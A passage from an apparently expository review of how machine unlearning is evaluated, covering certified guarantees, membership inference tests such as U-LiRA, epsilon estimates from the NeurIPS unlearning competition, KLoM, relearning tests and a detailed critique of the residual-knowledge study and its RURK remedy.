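
When Dolgova and Stich used both changes to remove an entire category from CIFAR-10, the unlearned model had a test accuracy of 83.4%, compared with 86.1% for a retrained one. Unlearning took less than a minute, compared with 46 minutes for retraining. But the certificate now holds only if the true distance is within the estimate, which is based on ten pairs. Even if a developer used the largest of the ten distances, ten pairs are too few to rule out, with 95% confidence, that up to a quarter of all pairs are further apart, so a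 δ of 0.00001 means little by comparison. They also show how to recalculate the guarantee if the estimate proves too low.

A proof can also contain a mistake, or the code may not match it. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) checks certified methods by calculating lower bounds on ε, including for model clipping on CIFAR-100. A lower bound above the certified ε would mean that the proof or the code has an error.

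### What a comparison of the two models reveals

Exact removal can expose the record it removes. Suppose a company publishes the average of ten values, 5.0, and after a deletion publishes the average of the other nine, 4.5. The ten values add up to 50 and the nine to 40.5, so the deleted value was 9.5. Nobody could have worked this out from the first average alone. The deletion still meets the definition of exact unlearning, since 4.5 is what the company would have calculated without the record.

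The guarantees for exact and certified unlearning describe the unlearned model on its own, so they don't protect against someone who also kept a copy of the original. For example, if a company publishes all its SISA models before and after deleting Anna's photo, anyone can see which model changed, and therefore which shard held the photo. The change in that model may reveal more, although retraining with a new seed also changes it in ways unrelated to her.

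Processing several deletions together helps protect individual values, because comparing the two averages then reveals only the sum of the deleted values. Adding noise to both averages also helps. With independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each, the estimate of a single deleted value would typically be off by about 1.3, because reconstructing it multiplies the two errors by ten and nine.

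## How is leftover influence told apart from variation between runs?

Most unlearning methods for neural networks come without a proof that they work, so researchers test them by comparing unlearned models with retrained ones. These comparisons always show some differences, because retrained models also differ from one another. A good test therefore needs a control that compares one retrained model with other retrained models in the same way. These models differ only by chance, so a valid measure should find no leftover influence in them.

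Raw disagreement between an unlearned model and a retrained one doesn't separate leftover influence from variation between runs. Hsu and colleagues count a disagreement when the two models give the same input different labels. Retraining is itself exact unlearning, yet two retrained models should disagree about as often as any two runs on the same data. For small CIFAR-10 classifiers, that was about one test image in ten. Hsu and colleagues' statement that exact unlearning would bring disagreement down to zero would therefore be true only if training involved no chance. Only disagreement beyond the level expected between two retrained models can be a sign of leftover influence.

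A developer can turn the control into a simple test. With 20 retrained models and one unlearned model, the developer calculates how often each of the 21 disagrees with the other 20 on the forget set, then ranks them by that rate. If the unlearned model were another draw from the distribution of retrained models, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it would have the highest disagreement rate one time in 21, or slightly under 5%.

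Passing this test proves little, because a method that always returned the same typical retrained model would pass even though its results would lack the variation that exact unlearning requires. Detecting this lack of variation takes several unlearned models. A measure that was always zero would also pass the control, so it makes sense to try the measure on the original model too, where it should show a clear difference.

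### What an average can hide

The simplest measure is the accuracy gap, the difference in accuracy on the forget set between the unlearned model and a retrained model. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), a report on the first unlearning competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, describes it as arguably the most common measure in the field.

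A small gap can hide a failure. Suppose the forget set contains 50 common photos and 50 unusual ones:

| Model | Accuracy on common photos | Accuracy on unusual photos | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| Unlearned | 40% | 100% | 70% |

The gap is zero, but the unlearned model still recognises every unusual photo and has lost the ability to recognise common ones.

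A large gap can also appear when unlearning has succeeded. Suppose each retrained model has a 50% chance of labeling each of 50 photos correctly. If the errors are independent, two retrained models will differ in accuracy on these photos by about 8 percentage points on average. A developer who compared a perfectly unlearned model with a single retrained model would typically see a gap of that size and might conclude that the method had failed.

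Uneven results like those in the table are likely in practice. In *Attribute-to-Delete*, Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) call the cause the "missing targets" problem. Many methods raise the loss on forget examples, but the loss on each one should rise only to the level it would have in a retrained model. The developer doesn't know that level, and for some examples it is no higher than before. Georgiev and colleagues followed individual CIFAR-10 images while a popular method called SCRUB unlearned them. Different images came close to their targets at different times, and many then overshot. Whenever the developer stops, the loss is too low on some images and too high on others, and these errors can cancel in the average.

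Unlearning also fails when it overshoots. If the model is far less confident about Anna's photo than any model that never saw it, an attacker can infer that someone asked to delete the photo. Researchers call this the Streisand effect.

### How many models a test needs

Looking at examples one at a time avoids this cancelling, but it requires more models. Most of these tests start from the probability $p$ that a model gives to the correct label and convert it into a score:

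$$s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 50% gives a score of 0, 90% gives 2.2 and 99% gives 4.6. Across many runs, these scores follow a bell curve more closely than the raw probabilities do.

Suppose the score for Anna's photo has a standard deviation of 1 across runs, and its average is 0.5 higher in unlearned models than in retrained ones. The best way to guess which kind of model produced a score is to pick "unlearned" if the score is above the midpoint between the two averages and "retrained" otherwise. That guess is right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, so a score from one model is very weak evidence of leftover influence.

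With a group of each kind, a developer can test whether the averages differ. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of models needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the difference in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For $d = 0.5$, $n$ is about 63. The table shows the smallest difference that groups of other sizes can reliably find.

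| Models per group | Smallest difference found with 80% power | Accuracy of the best threshold on one model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 73% |
| 20 | 0.89 | 67% |
| 63 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 128 | 0.35 | 57% |
| 512 | 0.18 | 53% |

These figures are for one example. If a developer tests 500 forget examples at the 5% level, about 25 will appear to show leftover influence even after exact unlearning. Running the same 500 tests between two groups of retrained models shows how many to expect by chance.

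### A separate membership test for each example

Shokri and colleagues introduced membership inference tests for machine learning in 2017. Their test learns one rule from a model's outputs on many examples and applies it to all of them, which works badly when some examples are much harder than others. A model can give a 90% probability to "cat" for an ordinary cat photo without having trained on it, but if it gives the same probability to "chair" for a cat photo mislabelled as a chair, it almost certainly trained on that photo. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues published a stronger test called LiRA, which makes a separate rule for each example.

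Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, adapted LiRA to unlearning and called the result U-LiRA. For a single example, it works like this:

1. Train many models on data that includes the example, then apply the unlearning method to each.
2. Train many other models without the example.
3. Record every model's score for the example and fit one bell curve to each group.
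4. Take the score $s$ of the model under test and compare the heights of the two curves at that point.

The estimated probability that the model trained on the example and then unlearned it is

$$\frac{N_u(s)}{N_u(s) + N_r(s)}$$

where $N_u$ is the curve for unlearned models and $N_r$ the curve for models that never saw the example. Suppose the curves have averages of 3 and 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A model that is 92% confident in the right label has a score of 2.5, which gives a probability of 0.73.

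Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They applied each unlearning method to every classifier 40 times, each time with a different forget set of 200 images from one category, producing 10,240 unlearned models per method. They used half of these to fit the curves, with 128 models per curve for each image, and the other half for testing. Because all 10,240 models come from only 256 training runs, they provide less evidence than 10,240 independently trained models would.

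Before unlearning, U-LiRA and the best single-rule test were both right more than 78% of the time. After SCRUB or a method that pushes many weights to zero, the single-rule test's accuracy fell below 55%, which suggests that unlearning had nearly succeeded. But U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the single-rule test's. Both tests ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so the single-rule test, which takes less compute, may be good enough for choosing between methods, even though it makes all of them look better than they are.

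Every method also made some of the forgotten images easier to identify than before. One method, which raises the loss on forgotten images while training further on retained ones, made U-LiRA more accurate on nearly 70% of the retained images too. The extra training probably made the model overfit to them.

Hayes and colleagues tested how much chance matters by taking one image and making 100 models that had unlearned it and 100 that had never trained on it. Within each group, only the order of the minibatches varied. The curves for the two groups were well apart, and U-LiRA gave the models that had unlearned the image an average membership probability above 0.9, but it misclassified ten of those 100 models. A result for one model and one image can therefore mislead, even when the unlearning method clearly fails on that image.

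U-LiRA can also miss leftover influence because it assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and real scores don't always do so. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case in which the scores of unlearned models had two peaks but the same average and spread as the scores of models that never saw the example. U-LiRA was right only 58% of the time, while a version that fitted a more flexible curve was right nearly 80% of the time.

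Another weakness comes from a shortcut in step 2. To save a lot of training, the experiment used models that had never trained on the image but had unlearned others, instead of retraining models. Both groups had therefore been through the unlearning method. Georgiev and colleagues point out that a method that turned every model into a random guesser would pass this test, because the guesser would treat forgotten and unseen images alike. Such a method would immediately fail a comparison with properly retrained models.

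### Estimating ε

The NeurIPS competition ran in late 2023 and attracted 1,121 teams. A model had been trained to estimate people's ages from photos of their faces, and the teams had to make it forget some of those people in about a fifth of the time that retraining takes. The teams couldn't see the photos, the models or the exact scoring rules.

The organisers ran each entry 512 times from the same original model and compared the results with 512 retrained models. For every forgotten photo, they tried many rules for telling the two groups apart by their scores. Some rules used a single threshold, while others flagged scores between two thresholds, which helps when one group's scores are more tightly bunched than the other's.

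Each rule gives a lower bound on ε, the same kind of bound that audits of certified methods use. Suppose a rule flags a share $c$ of unlearned models and a share $f$ of retrained models. Under (ε, δ)-indistinguishability, $c$ can be at most $e^{\varepsilon} f + \delta$, so

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{c - \delta}{f}$$

If a test flags 5% of unlearned models and 1% of models retrained without the deleted data, and δ is 0, then ε is at least ln 5, or about 1.6. When both kinds of model are equally common, the test is right only 52% of the time, because it misses 95% of unlearned models. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so accuracy alone would make the unlearning method look nearly perfect. But five out of six models the test flags are unlearned ones.

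The bound depends heavily on δ. It falls to about 1.4 when δ = 0.01, and the same result gives no bound when δ = 0.05.

The bound also holds with the two groups swapped, and for the models that a rule doesn't flag. The organisers' formula for each rule was

$$\hat\varepsilon = \max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-m}{f},\; \ln\frac{1-\delta-f}{m}\right\}$$

where $m = 1 - c$ is the share of unlearned models that the rule misses. They kept the highest value from any rule as the estimate for that photo.

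The estimate depends on the threshold. In the earlier case, with averages half a standard deviation apart, the threshold that best separates the two groups flags about 60% of unlearned models and 40% of retrained ones, so ε is at least 0.4. A higher threshold that flags 3.4% of unlearned models and 1% of retrained ones raises the bound to 1.2. The rarest scores can give the strongest evidence, but their frequencies are the hardest to measure. For example, if a threshold flags 5% of 512 unlearned models and 1% of 512 retrained ones, the counts are only about 26 and five. The estimate is then about 1.6, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.7 to 2.6.

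Picking the best of many rules also pushes the estimate up. If both groups consist of retrained models, the true ε is zero, but about 16% of the time exactly four of the five highest scores will come from the group labelled "unlearned". A threshold just below those five scores can then give an estimate of ln 4, or about 1.4. An estimated ε is therefore hard to interpret without the estimates the same procedure gives for two groups of retrained models.

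In one check, Triantafillou and colleagues chose the rules with one set of models and applied them to a fresh set. The unlearning methods then looked slightly better, which suggests that some of the apparent leftover influence was noise. The ranking of the methods didn't change.

The organisers scored each entry by giving points for each photo in the forget set, halving them for every extra 0.5 of ε, and averaging the results. They then reduced the score if the entry made the model less accurate than a retrained one on the retain set or on test photos.

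After the competition, the organisers repeated the evaluation with 1,024 models per group and new models for every repetition. Several entries beat the established methods, though the organisers acknowledge that the comparison was a little unfair because the teams had developed their entries to do well on this score. The entry that forgot best began by resetting 99% of the weights, and it received the largest penalty for lost accuracy. Some photos were hard for every method, but the hardest photos for the two entries that forgot best didn't overlap much.

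The results also confirmed that the accuracy gap is a poor guide to forgetting. Several methods had similar gaps but very different scores for forgetting. The gap did identify the weakest method, a little further training on the retain set, which left an accuracy of 93.6% on the forget set compared with 85.6% after retraining.

One entry was underrated when every run started from the same original model. It added no noise of its own, so its results from a single starting point probably couldn't cover the whole range of retrained models. Training a new original model for each run avoids the problem but takes far more computation. Twenty repetitions with 1,024 models per group require 20,480 original models and as many retrained ones. Drawing repeatedly from a pool of 8,192 of each gave similar scores with less than half the training.

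### The divergence of margins

Georgiev and colleagues replaced the search for the best rule with a direct measure of how far apart the two groups are. For each image, they record every model's margin, which is how strongly the model favours the correct category over the others. They then calculate

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_r \,\Vert\, P_u) = \int P_r(s)\,\ln\frac{P_r(s)}{P_u(s)}\,ds$$

where $P_r$ is the distribution of margins in retrained models and $P_u$ the distribution in unlearned ones. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so they call the measure the KL divergence of margins, or KLoM. It is zero when the distributions match. For two bell curves with the same spread and averages $d$ standard deviations apart, it equals $d^2/2$, so a difference of 0.5 gives 0.125.

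KLoM is steadier than ε because it averages over the whole distribution, while ε depends on the most revealing outcome. However, a rare outcome that reveals a deletion may barely change KLoM. A random guesser does badly on KLoM because its margins are very different from those of retrained models.

The evaluation used 100 unlearned and 100 retrained models for each method, with one set of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and another on part of ImageNet. It measured KLoM on forgotten, retained and unseen images, and reported the 95th percentile as well as the average so that a few badly handled images would still affect the results.

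They also scored full retraining on the same scale as a control. An estimate of KLoM is almost never exactly zero, even when it compares identical procedures. If a developer fitted a bell curve to the outputs of each group of 100 models, two groups of retrained models would get a KLoM of about 0.02 on average, so an unlearning method with that score would be as close to full retraining as this test could measure.

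Several earlier methods did worse overall than leaving the original model unchanged. Georgiev and colleagues' method, which trains the model to match estimates of what retrained models would output, came close to full retraining. Its largest errors were on retained images, so testing only the forget set would have missed them.

### Relearning time

Relearning tests check for knowledge that no longer shows in a model's answers. In 2020, Golatkar and colleagues proposed comparing how many passes over the forget set an unlearned model and a retrained model each need to learn it.

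Relearning time varies between retrained models, and the relearning run adds randomness of its own, such as the order of the examples. Suppose the loss on the forget set falls exponentially from $L_0$ at a rate $k$ per pass. The number of passes needed to reach a target loss $c$ is then

$$t = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{L_0}{c}$$

With $L_0 = 2$, $c = 0.1$ and $k = 0.5$, relearning takes 6.0 passes. A run that learns 10% more slowly takes 6.7, and one that learns at the original speed but starts from a loss of 2.6 takes 6.5. Counted in whole passes, the first run takes six and the other two take seven, so a difference of one pass can easily arise without any leftover influence.

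Repeating the relearning run on the same model helps only up to a point. If a developer tests $n$ models and relearns each one $r$ times, the standard error of the average relearning time is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_m^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{nr}}$$

where $\sigma_m$ is the standard deviation between models and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation between relearning runs on the same model. Suppose both are one pass. Ten models relearned five times each give a standard error of 0.35 passes, while 50 models relearned once each give 0.20, for the same number of relearning runs. The second option requires 40 more models, though, and training those is usually the expensive part.

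A relearning test can also teach the model something new. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* with TOFU, a popular set of questions about 200 invented authors. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about these authors and trained the language model Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU, so it couldn't have known anything about the authors. Its accuracy still improved significantly on questions it hadn't trained on, presumably because the questions share patterns that help a model guess the answers.

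If Phi-1.5 had been an unlearned model, the improvement would have looked like the return of hidden knowledge. Researchers have to measure this effect on a model that never saw the forget set. If relearning raises an unlearned model's accuracy from 30% to 50%, and the same training raises a retrained model's from 30% to 45%, only 5 of the 20 points could be due to leftover influence, and even those could be chance if only one model of each kind was tested.

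Feng and colleagues also found that models tended to relearn from fewer examples when the relearning data had the same format as the unlearning data, such as multiple-choice questions in both cases. A model may therefore relearn slowly because the tester picked a different format, even though it still has the knowledge.

### When retraining many models is too expensive

Retraining a large language model even once is usually impractical, let alone 63 times. Triantafillou and colleagues note that if testing a method takes much more computation than retraining, there is little point in using it. A developer could test a method once and then rely on it for later requests, but only if it works equally well on new data. When the organisers tried the competition entries on a set of handwritten characters, with light tuning, some still beat the established methods and others did not.

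One substitute is to test unlearning only on data from a short final stage of training. Retraining without the forget set then means repeating only that stage, starting from the same pretrained model. This works if the pretraining data doesn't contain the forget set, which testers can ensure by inventing the examples.

To tell leftover influence apart from variation between runs, Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned 40 copies of PaLM 2, a Google language model, each with a different data order. They trained all 40 on about 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers, and 20 of them also on 300 planted examples: 100 random strings, 100 pieces of invented private information and 100 false answers. They then applied two simple unlearning methods to each kind of planted example separately.

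U-LiRA's curves were fitted to ten models per group, and the test was then tried on the other ten. With groups that small, a single example can reliably reveal only differences of about 1.25 standard deviations or more, but the test combined results from 100 examples at a time. When the unlearning method was further training on ordinary data, U-LiRA was right at least 80% of the time for the private information and the false answers, however long unlearning continued. After two passes of unlearning, scores for the random strings were close to those of models that had never seen them. Further unlearning pushed the scores past that level, and the test could identify the strings again.

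Random strings are the easiest planted examples to make, but they were also the easiest to unlearn in this experiment. A method that removes them might still fail to remove natural text, so planted examples need to resemble the data people will ask to delete.

Planted examples can also provide a control within a single model. A developer writes 1,000 invented biographies, trains the model on 500 chosen at random, and then unlearns those 500. Using a rule chosen in advance, such as whether the model assigns a biography a high probability, the developer guesses which ones were used in training. Because the split was random, the guesses should be right about 50% of the time if no influence remains, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. An accuracy of 60% would be very strong evidence of leftover influence. The seed matters much less in this test because an unusual run affects both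 sets of biographies in the same way. However, a model that unlearning has reduced to random guessing would also pass, so the developer must check that the model still works.

Another substitute is to run a multi-model test on much smaller models and assume that the large one behaves the same way. This is risky because a model's size affects how much its results vary between runs. Fehlauer and colleagues, for instance, saw the predictions of different runs converge again only in larger language models. If the standard deviation between runs is twice as high in the small models, detecting a difference that would take 63 large models per group would take about 250 small ones.

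## Do classifiers still recognise altered versions of forgotten images?

An unlearned model could pass a test on the forgotten images themselves and still label slightly altered copies of them better than a retrained model does. The short workshop paper *Are We Really Unlearning?* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2025) first described this problem and called it residual knowledge. The full study, which Hsu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS later that year, adds a mathematical argument, experiments on three image datasets and a remedy. They worry, for example, that if someone withdraws from a service that lets people pay by showing their face, the system might still accept a slightly altered photo of that person.

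### Disagreement and the residual knowledge ratio

The disagreement rate for a forget image is the share of its altered copies that an unlearned model and a retrained model label differently, including copies that both get wrong. The residual knowledge ratio counts only correct labels. To estimate this ratio, Hsu and colleagues give the same 100 altered copies to both models and divide the unlearned model's number of correct labels by the retrained model's. In the main experiments, they alter the images by adding random noise to every pixel value. The noise has a standard deviation τ of up to about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the changes are hard to see.

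For the whole forget set, they average the ratios of the individual images, which can be misleading:

| Forget image | Correct copies, unlearned model | Correct copies, retrained model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Second | 40 | 100 | 0.4 |

The average ratio is 2.2, even though the unlearned model labelled only 60 copies correctly and the retrained model labelled 105. A few images on which one retrained model happens to do poorly can therefore push the average above 1. If the retrained model labels none of the copies correctly, the ratio is undefined.

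Hsu and colleagues state that disagreement approaches zero as the ratio approaches 1, but this isn't true in general. If there are 100 copies and each model correctly labels a different 50, the ratio is 1 but the models disagree about all 100.

### Is disagreement unavoidable?

Hsu and colleagues argue that disagreement near a given image is inevitable in high dimensions, even if the unlearning method has an (ε, δ) guarantee. They treat an image with $d$ pixel values as a point in $d$-dimensional space and scale it to length 1, which puts it on the surface of a sphere. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has $d = 3{,}072$.

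The argument relies on an isoperimetric inequality, a result about how fast a region grows when its border moves outwards. If a region covers at least half of the sphere, the points within a distance τ of it cover at least this share of the surface:

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(d-1)\tau^2/2}$$

On an ordinary three-dimensional sphere of radius 1, adding a strip 0.03 wide to a hemisphere raises its share of the surface from 50% to 51.5%. In 3,072 dimensions, the same strip raises it to at least 84%, because most of the sphere's surface lies very close to any equator. So if two models disagree on half of the sphere, at least 84% of all points are within 0.03 of a disagreement.

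The proof assumes that the two models agree on at most half of the sphere. Hsu and colleagues say this is easy to satisfy when there are more than two categories. Two models that picked among ten labels at random would agree only 10% of the time, but trained models agree on most photographs. Most points on the sphere look like noise, though, and the study doesn't measure how often the models agree there.

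This assumption may matter less than it seems. By the same kind of inequality, adding a strip about 0.023 wide to a region that covers only 10% of the sphere expands it to cover at least half. A bigger problem is that the result is about random points on the sphere, and photographs make up a negligible part of the sphere. The geometry also applies to any two classifiers that disagree often enough, including two retrained models, so it isn't evidence that anything survived unlearning.

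The full theorem combines the geometry with the (ε, δ) guarantee. It puts the probability of a disagreement at or near a given image at no less than

$$\frac{2\delta}{1-e^{-\varepsilon}}\left(1 - O\!\left[\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-2\varepsilon-(d-1)\tau^2/2}\right]\right)$$

where $O$ hides an unspecified constant. Even if the second factor is 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 give a probability of only about 0.00003, or one in 30,000. A bound that small can't explain an effect that appears in several percent of images.

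The proof doesn't establish even this small probability. It starts from a lemma that a certain large gap between the two procedures has a probability of at most $2\delta/(1-e^{-\varepsilon})$, then treats this upper limit as the actual probability. The actual probability could be zero, just as a disease that affects at most three people in 100,000 may affect nobody. For a fixed δ, the formula also grows as ε shrinks, which would implausibly mean that stricter guarantees lead to more disagreement. If ε and δ are equal and shrink towards zero, the first factor approaches 2, although Hsu and colleagues say it approaches zero.

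An (ε, δ) guarantee covers altered images. The definition applies to sets of models, and one such set is the models that correctly label at least 90 of 100 altered copies of Anna's photo. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, if 10% of retrained models are in that set, at most about 27% of unlearned models can be.

### What the experiments found

The experiments measure the effect directly, so they don't depend on the theorem. Hsu and colleagues used three datasets and removed half of one category from each:

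- Small CIFAR-5 has 200 training images from each of the first five CIFAR-10 categories. The forget set is 100 pictures of airplanes.
- The full CIFAR-10 experiment trained on 4,000 images per category and removed 2,000 pictures of airplanes.
- ImageNet-100 has 100 ImageNet categories with about 1,300 images each.

They compared their remedy with 11 existing methods on small CIFAR-5, eight on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet-100, running three trials of each.

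Some methods hardly unlearned anything. On CIFAR-10, retrained models mislabelled 9.5% of the forget images, while the original models mislabelled none. Training the whole network or only its last layers further on the retain set also left the error at 0%. The average ratio for these methods stayed above 1, much as it did for the original model, but ordinary accuracy on the forget set was enough to show that they had failed. Two other methods overshot, mislabelling more than 60% of the forget images, and their ratios were below 1 even without noise.

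The more interesting methods are those whose accuracy on unaltered images looks about right. One is NTK, which approximates the network by a linear model and calculates a single correction to the network's weights. Another is noisy gradient descent (NGD), which continues training on the retain set and adds noise to each step. The table shows the percentage of forget images, or altered copies of them, that each model labelled correctly.

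| Dataset | Model | No noise | τ = 0.013 | τ = 0.028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-5 | Original | 100 | 99.5 | 88.4 |
| Small CIFAR-5 | Retrained | 87.0 | 85.0 | 72.5 |
| Small CIFAR-5 | NTK | 93.0 | 90.1 | 81.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 100 | 99.4 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Retrained | 89.8 | 85.2 | 75.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | NGD | 86.4 | 49.9 | 11.4 |

NTK classified more of the noisy copies correctly than the retrained model at every noise level, which is consistent with some influence from the forgotten images remaining. NGD did worse than the retrained model. With the larger amount of noise, it classified only 11% of the copies correctly, compared with 75% for the retrained model.

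### How many images have a ratio above 1

Even with NGD, some individual images had a ratio above 1:

| τ | NTK, of 100 images | NGD, of 2,000 images | NGD, share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.006 | 5 | 105 | 5.25% |
| 0.013 | 11 | 170 | 8.50% |
| 0.019 | 26 | 186 | 9.30% |
| 0.028 | 45 | 142 | 7.10% |
| 0.031 | 48 | 139 | 6.95% |

Hsu and colleagues give two figures for CIFAR-10, each for a different amount of noise (τ). They report more than 7% of forget images in the introduction, at a τ of about 0.03, which fits the 7.10% at 0.028. The figure in their appendix is more than 8%, or about 160 images, at a τ of 0.013, where the exact value is 8.5%, or 170 images.

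The 8.5% has a reported margin of ±2.79 percentage points, which is the standard error for a share of 100 images. For 2,000 images, it would be about 0.6 percentage points. Neither margin measures how much the share would change with another pair of models, which is the more important uncertainty.

The zeros in the first row are misleading, because even without noise NGD correctly labelled between 96 and 150 images that the retrained model got wrong. The retrained model mislabelled 204 of the 2,000 CIFAR-10 forget images, NGD mislabelled 272, and the two disagreed about 368. Let $x$ be the number of images that only NGD got right. Then only the retrained model got $x + 68$ right, and both models were wrong in the other $300 - 2x$ disagreements. That number can't be negative, so $x$ is at most 150. It also can't exceed $204 - x$, the total number of images that both models got wrong, so $x$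 is at least 96.

NGD therefore correctly labelled at least 96 unaltered images that the retrained model got wrong, yet the count of ratios above 1 is zero. The denominator is zero for each of these images, so the count apparently leaves them out, although they are the clearest cases of what the ratio should detect. The same problem affects another experiment, in which Hsu and colleagues removed a whole category. A retrained model then never gives the forgotten label, so the ratio has no value for any image. They still report curves but don't explain how they handled the zeros.

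### Would two retrained models look different?

A ratio above 1 is evidence of leftover influence only if it appears more often than it would between two retrained models. Hsu and colleagues don't report that comparison. They leave the retrained model out of their graphs because its ratio is "exactly 1", and they list its disagreement as zero at every noise level. Both figures come from comparing a retrained model with itself.

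Symmetry gives an idea of what the control would show. If both models are random draws from the same retraining procedure, each is equally likely to have the higher count for an image. Leaving aside zero denominators, the expected share of images with a ratio above 1 is

$$\frac{1-t}{2}$$

where $t$ is the share of images for which the two counts are equal. If 80% of images tie, 10% will have a ratio above 1 on average, which is more than NGD's highest share. Even 100 correct copies against 99 counts as a ratio above 1. The CIFAR-10 shares could therefore be entirely due to run-to-run variation, though without the control nobody can tell.

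NTK's 48% is harder to explain this way, since it would require ties on only about 4% of the images. But the retrained model in that comparison seems to have been unusually poor. It mislabelled 13 of the 100 unaltered forget images, while three retrained models averaged 8.33. If it was one of those three, the other two averaged six errors, so at least one of them got seven or more images right that this one got wrong. The same kind of counting as for NGD gives six or seven such images for NTK. On unaltered images, then, another retrained model would have shown at least as much "residual knowledge" as NTK.

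The small CIFAR-5 comparison has another flaw, with the opposite effect. Hsu and colleagues state that they trained all the models from scratch, but in their detailed description they write that for small CIFAR-5 they first trained a network on the full CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned it. The full dataset presumably included the forget images, so the "retrained" model may itself have learned from them, which would make the ratios too low. The CIFAR-10 experiment doesn't have this problem.

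Three trials is also a small number. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) reports that results for image classifiers can depend heavily on the seed used to train the original model, so an evaluation should start from several original models. It also finds that retrained models typically vary less than unlearned models that start from different originals. This is some reason to expect retrained models to differ only modestly, but it doesn't replace an image-by-image comparison.

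Hsu and colleagues repeated the test with alterations calculated from the model instead of random noise. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel slightly in the direction that most affects the loss, and projected gradient descent (PGD) does this in several smaller steps. They calculated the alterations on the unlearned model, then tested the retrained model on the same altered images. An alteration tailored to one model usually affects that model more than others, so even two retrained models could give ratios away from 1 in this test. On small CIFAR-5, most methods had ratios above 1 with random noise and FGSM, but several of them stayed close to 1 with ten steps of PGD.

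No independent replication of the study seems to have appeared. Xiao et al. (2025), in *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals*, found traces of forgotten data with a different test. Their attack was up to 1.90 times as accurate as earlier ones at inferring membership for whole categories, but only up to 1.12 times as accurate for individual examples. This supports the claim that approximate unlearning leaves traces of the data, but Xiao et al. did not test whether models recognise altered images.

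### RURK

The remedy that Hsu and colleagues propose is called RURK, for robust unlearning that suppresses residual knowledge. It fine-tunes the original model to minimise

$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(x,y)\in R} \ell(x,y) \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{(x,y)\in F} \kappa(x,y)$$

where $|R|$ and $|F|$ are the sizes of the retain and forget sets and $\ell$ is the ordinary loss. The first term keeps the model accurate on the retain set. In the second, $\kappa$ is the average loss on altered copies of a forget image that the model still labels correctly. The minus sign rewards the model for getting these copies wrong, and λ sets the size of the reward.

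If λ is 0.03 and the average loss on the altered copies rises from 0.2 to 2.0, the second term improves by 0.054. This rise in loss corresponds to the probability of the right label falling from about 82% to 14%. The change is worthwhile if the retain loss increases by less than 0.054.

RURK lowers only the numerator of the ratio, because calculating the denominator would take a retrained model. Nothing in the formula stops this reduction once the model recognises altered copies only as often as a retrained model would. This is the "missing targets" problem that Georgiev and colleagues described, but for altered images.

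*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) takes a related approach, AMUN. It fine-tunes the model on the nearest adversarial examples of each image to be forgotten, slightly altered copies that the model misclassifies. This lowers the model's confidence in the forgotten images while keeping the changes local.

In practice, Hsu and colleagues simplified RURK to save computation. They made one noisy copy of each forget image at a time and didn't check whether the model still recognised it. Their code also includes a separate term for the unaltered forget images. The CIFAR-10 results were:

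| Method | Error on forget set | Test accuracy | Membership test fooled | Average gap | Passes to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 9.5% | 93.3% | 22.5% | 0 | 17.3 |
| NGD | 10.7% | 90.7% | 3.7% | 6.27 | 20.7 |
| NegGrad+ | 14.0% | 92.0% | 18.2% | 2.71 | 1.0 |
| SCRUB | 12.5% | 92.7% | 7.1% | 4.84 | over 30 |
| RURK | 14.6% | 92.6% | 18.2% | 2.65 | over 30 |

NegGrad+ lowers the loss on the retain set while raising it on the unaltered forget images. The average gap is the mean difference from the retrained model, in percentage points, across the first three measures and retain-set accuracy.

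RURK has the smallest gap, but its lead over NegGrad+ is only 0.06 points, and two of its four measures had a standard deviation of more than two points across trials. The difference in relearning time is much larger. NegGrad+ relearned in a single pass, which Hsu and colleagues take as a sign that it kept knowledge of the forget set. That seems reasonable, but RURK and SCRUB took more than 30 passes, compared with 17 for a retrained model, so they relearned too slowly to match it. On small CIFAR-5, RURK relearned in two passes, slightly fewer than the retrained model's 3.3.

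The comparison with NegGrad+ also doesn't show that the altered copies helped. On CIFAR-10, RURK gave the unaltered forget images a weight of 0.03, 30 times the 0.001 that NegGrad+ gave them, and it trained for two passes instead of one. RURK gave the altered copies a weight of only 0.00045.

Small CIFAR-5 provides better evidence that noise matters. With no noise in the copies, RURK left the forget-set error at 0%, with an average gap of 5.33. With noise at τ = 0.03 and the same weights, the error rose to 5.7%, closer to the retrained model's 8.3%, and the gap fell to 2.60. At τ = 0.1, the error was 29.7% and the gap was 14.60. A developer would need to choose τ carefully, and this comparison required a retrained model.

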